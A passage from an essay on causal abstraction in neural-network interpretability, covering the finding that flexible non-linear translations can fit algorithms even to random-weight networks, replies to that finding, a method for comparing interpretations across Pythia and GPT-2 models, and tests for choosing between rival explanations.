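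A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the paper also reports experiments. One used small networks trained on hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. With linear translations, such as rotations, the step-by-step algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the first. With a flexible non-linear translation, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stored each step disappeared. The non-linear translation also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

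The experiments with language models are more striking. The models read a short story in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and they have to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person the story introduced first or second, and then names the other one. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters:

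- Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear translation aligned the algorithm with all four.
- The alignment was perfect for all four models *before* training, when their weights were random. It was less accurate for the two smallest models after training.
- The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, while linear translations came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete.

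These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If a network with random weights seems to follow the algorithm, the translation must be supplying much of the solution.

The alignment for a random network probably depends on memorising names. The test stories in the main experiments were new, but the names in them could be familiar. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random version. They could still align it with the trained version, perfectly with a non-linear translation and reasonably well with a linear one.

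We can't just ban non-linear translations, because some networks store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a network's state recorded a symbol's identity while the magnitude recorded its position. A search restricted to linear translations could miss a mechanism like this. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated translation.

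### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions, physical systems count as carrying out far too many computations. Many philosophers hoped to solve this problem by requiring the system's causal structure to match the computation's. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if we may translate the system's states however we like.

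Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that the network implements all these algorithms. They argue that each alignment seems faultless to an interventionist, because we know exactly how to manipulate the network to get any result the algorithm predicts, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. But most of the algorithms, like the one-step circuit, lack explanatory value because they don't help us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

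They cite some evidence that a good alignment helps with this. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear translations to locate the variables of an algorithm in language models, and could then predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

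Geiger and colleagues' reply is less convincing where it says that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This was true mainly of one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of translation. The other algorithms reached near-perfect accuracy, so we can't count on the difficulty of learning an alignment to rule out bad alignments.

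The appeal to generalisation is much stronger, and the experiment with new names supports it. That experiment distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but it does not show which translation of the trained network is right. Both the linear and the non-linear alignment generalised to new names, and the non-linear one did better. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, which is some reason to try linear translations first. They expect the appropriate restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task.

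### Many circuits for one network, one algorithm for many

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. The ten copies of h2 are a simple case of the second finding, since we could align AND with all ten or, in a pruned circuit, with whichever copy we kept.

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without first having to say what that interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

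To test this, they make a variant of each network by altering only components outside its circuit, so the variant should keep the same interpretation. They then check whether each network's internal states are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of states into the other. The two networks get a score of 0 if a network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

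The first test of this method used networks whose algorithms were already known. The task was to judge whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of the six hand-written algorithms, four sorted the list and two relied on counting. Each algorithm had 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. This is good evidence that the method can detect large differences between mechanisms that produce nearly the same outputs.

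Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the same kind of task as the mango story. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M to learn how the much larger Pythia-2.8B does the task. But some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

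Intermediate scores are hard to interpret, such as the 0.48 that Sun and Toneva found when they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech. The method also depends on the techniques it is meant to improve on. If a circuit search misses redundant parts, a variant that alters those parts may no longer have the same mechanism. Because the comparison of internal states is linear, it may also miss similarities that only a non-linear translation would reveal.

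Earlier work on Pythia found that larger models use more components for this task even when the algorithm stays the same. As with the ten copies of h2, the smallest difference from a model with some other capacity may therefore grow with model size if we count components, but it needn't if we count the algorithm's variables.

### Choosing between rival differences

A smallest difference in a trained network therefore depends on which alignments we permit. Suppose a network computes exclusive or, meets all five of Sutter and colleagues' conditions, and has room for either of the algorithms we considered earlier. If we don't restrict the translations, "or, but not and" fits the network, and so does the algorithm that checks for LEFT and RIGHT.

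If we align the network with "or, but not and", we get inclusive or by holding AND at 0. When we align the same network with the other algorithm, we can't get inclusive or by holding any variables fixed. LEFT and RIGHT are both 0 when both inputs are on and when both are off, so the output would have to be the same in both cases, but inclusive or gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

The smallest difference also depends on which inputs we test. A tiny rise in h2's threshold makes the network compute inclusive or with the original inputs, but not with slightly stronger ones.

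The language model that names Juana shows what could support one proposed difference over another. Suppose we ask why it names the person who receives the mango rather than always naming whoever the story introduced second. Under the proposed algorithm, the smallest difference is holding one variable at the value it has when the first person is the giver. This single change to the algorithm meant replacing half the dimensions of a translated layer in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Another researcher might propose a different translation or a different set of components.

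Success on new inputs is the most important evidence. If a researcher finds her intervention using one set of names and sentence patterns, it should also make the model name the second person in stories with other names and patterns. The evidence is stronger still if the same alignment predicts the result of an intervention that she didn't use to find the alignment. For example, holding the variable at its other value should make the model always name the person introduced first.

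She should also run the same search on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, including on new names, her result is weak evidence of what the trained network learned. She can report how accuracy changes as she allows more complicated translations, as Sutter and colleagues do. An intervention that she can find with a simple translation in the trained network, but not in the random one, has more support than one that needs a very flexible translation in both.

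Several proposals may pass all of these tests. They could describe the same mechanism in different ways or identify separate parts that back each other up. Disabling the parts separately and then together would help distinguish these cases. If the parts back each other up, the smallest difference has to include more than one of them.
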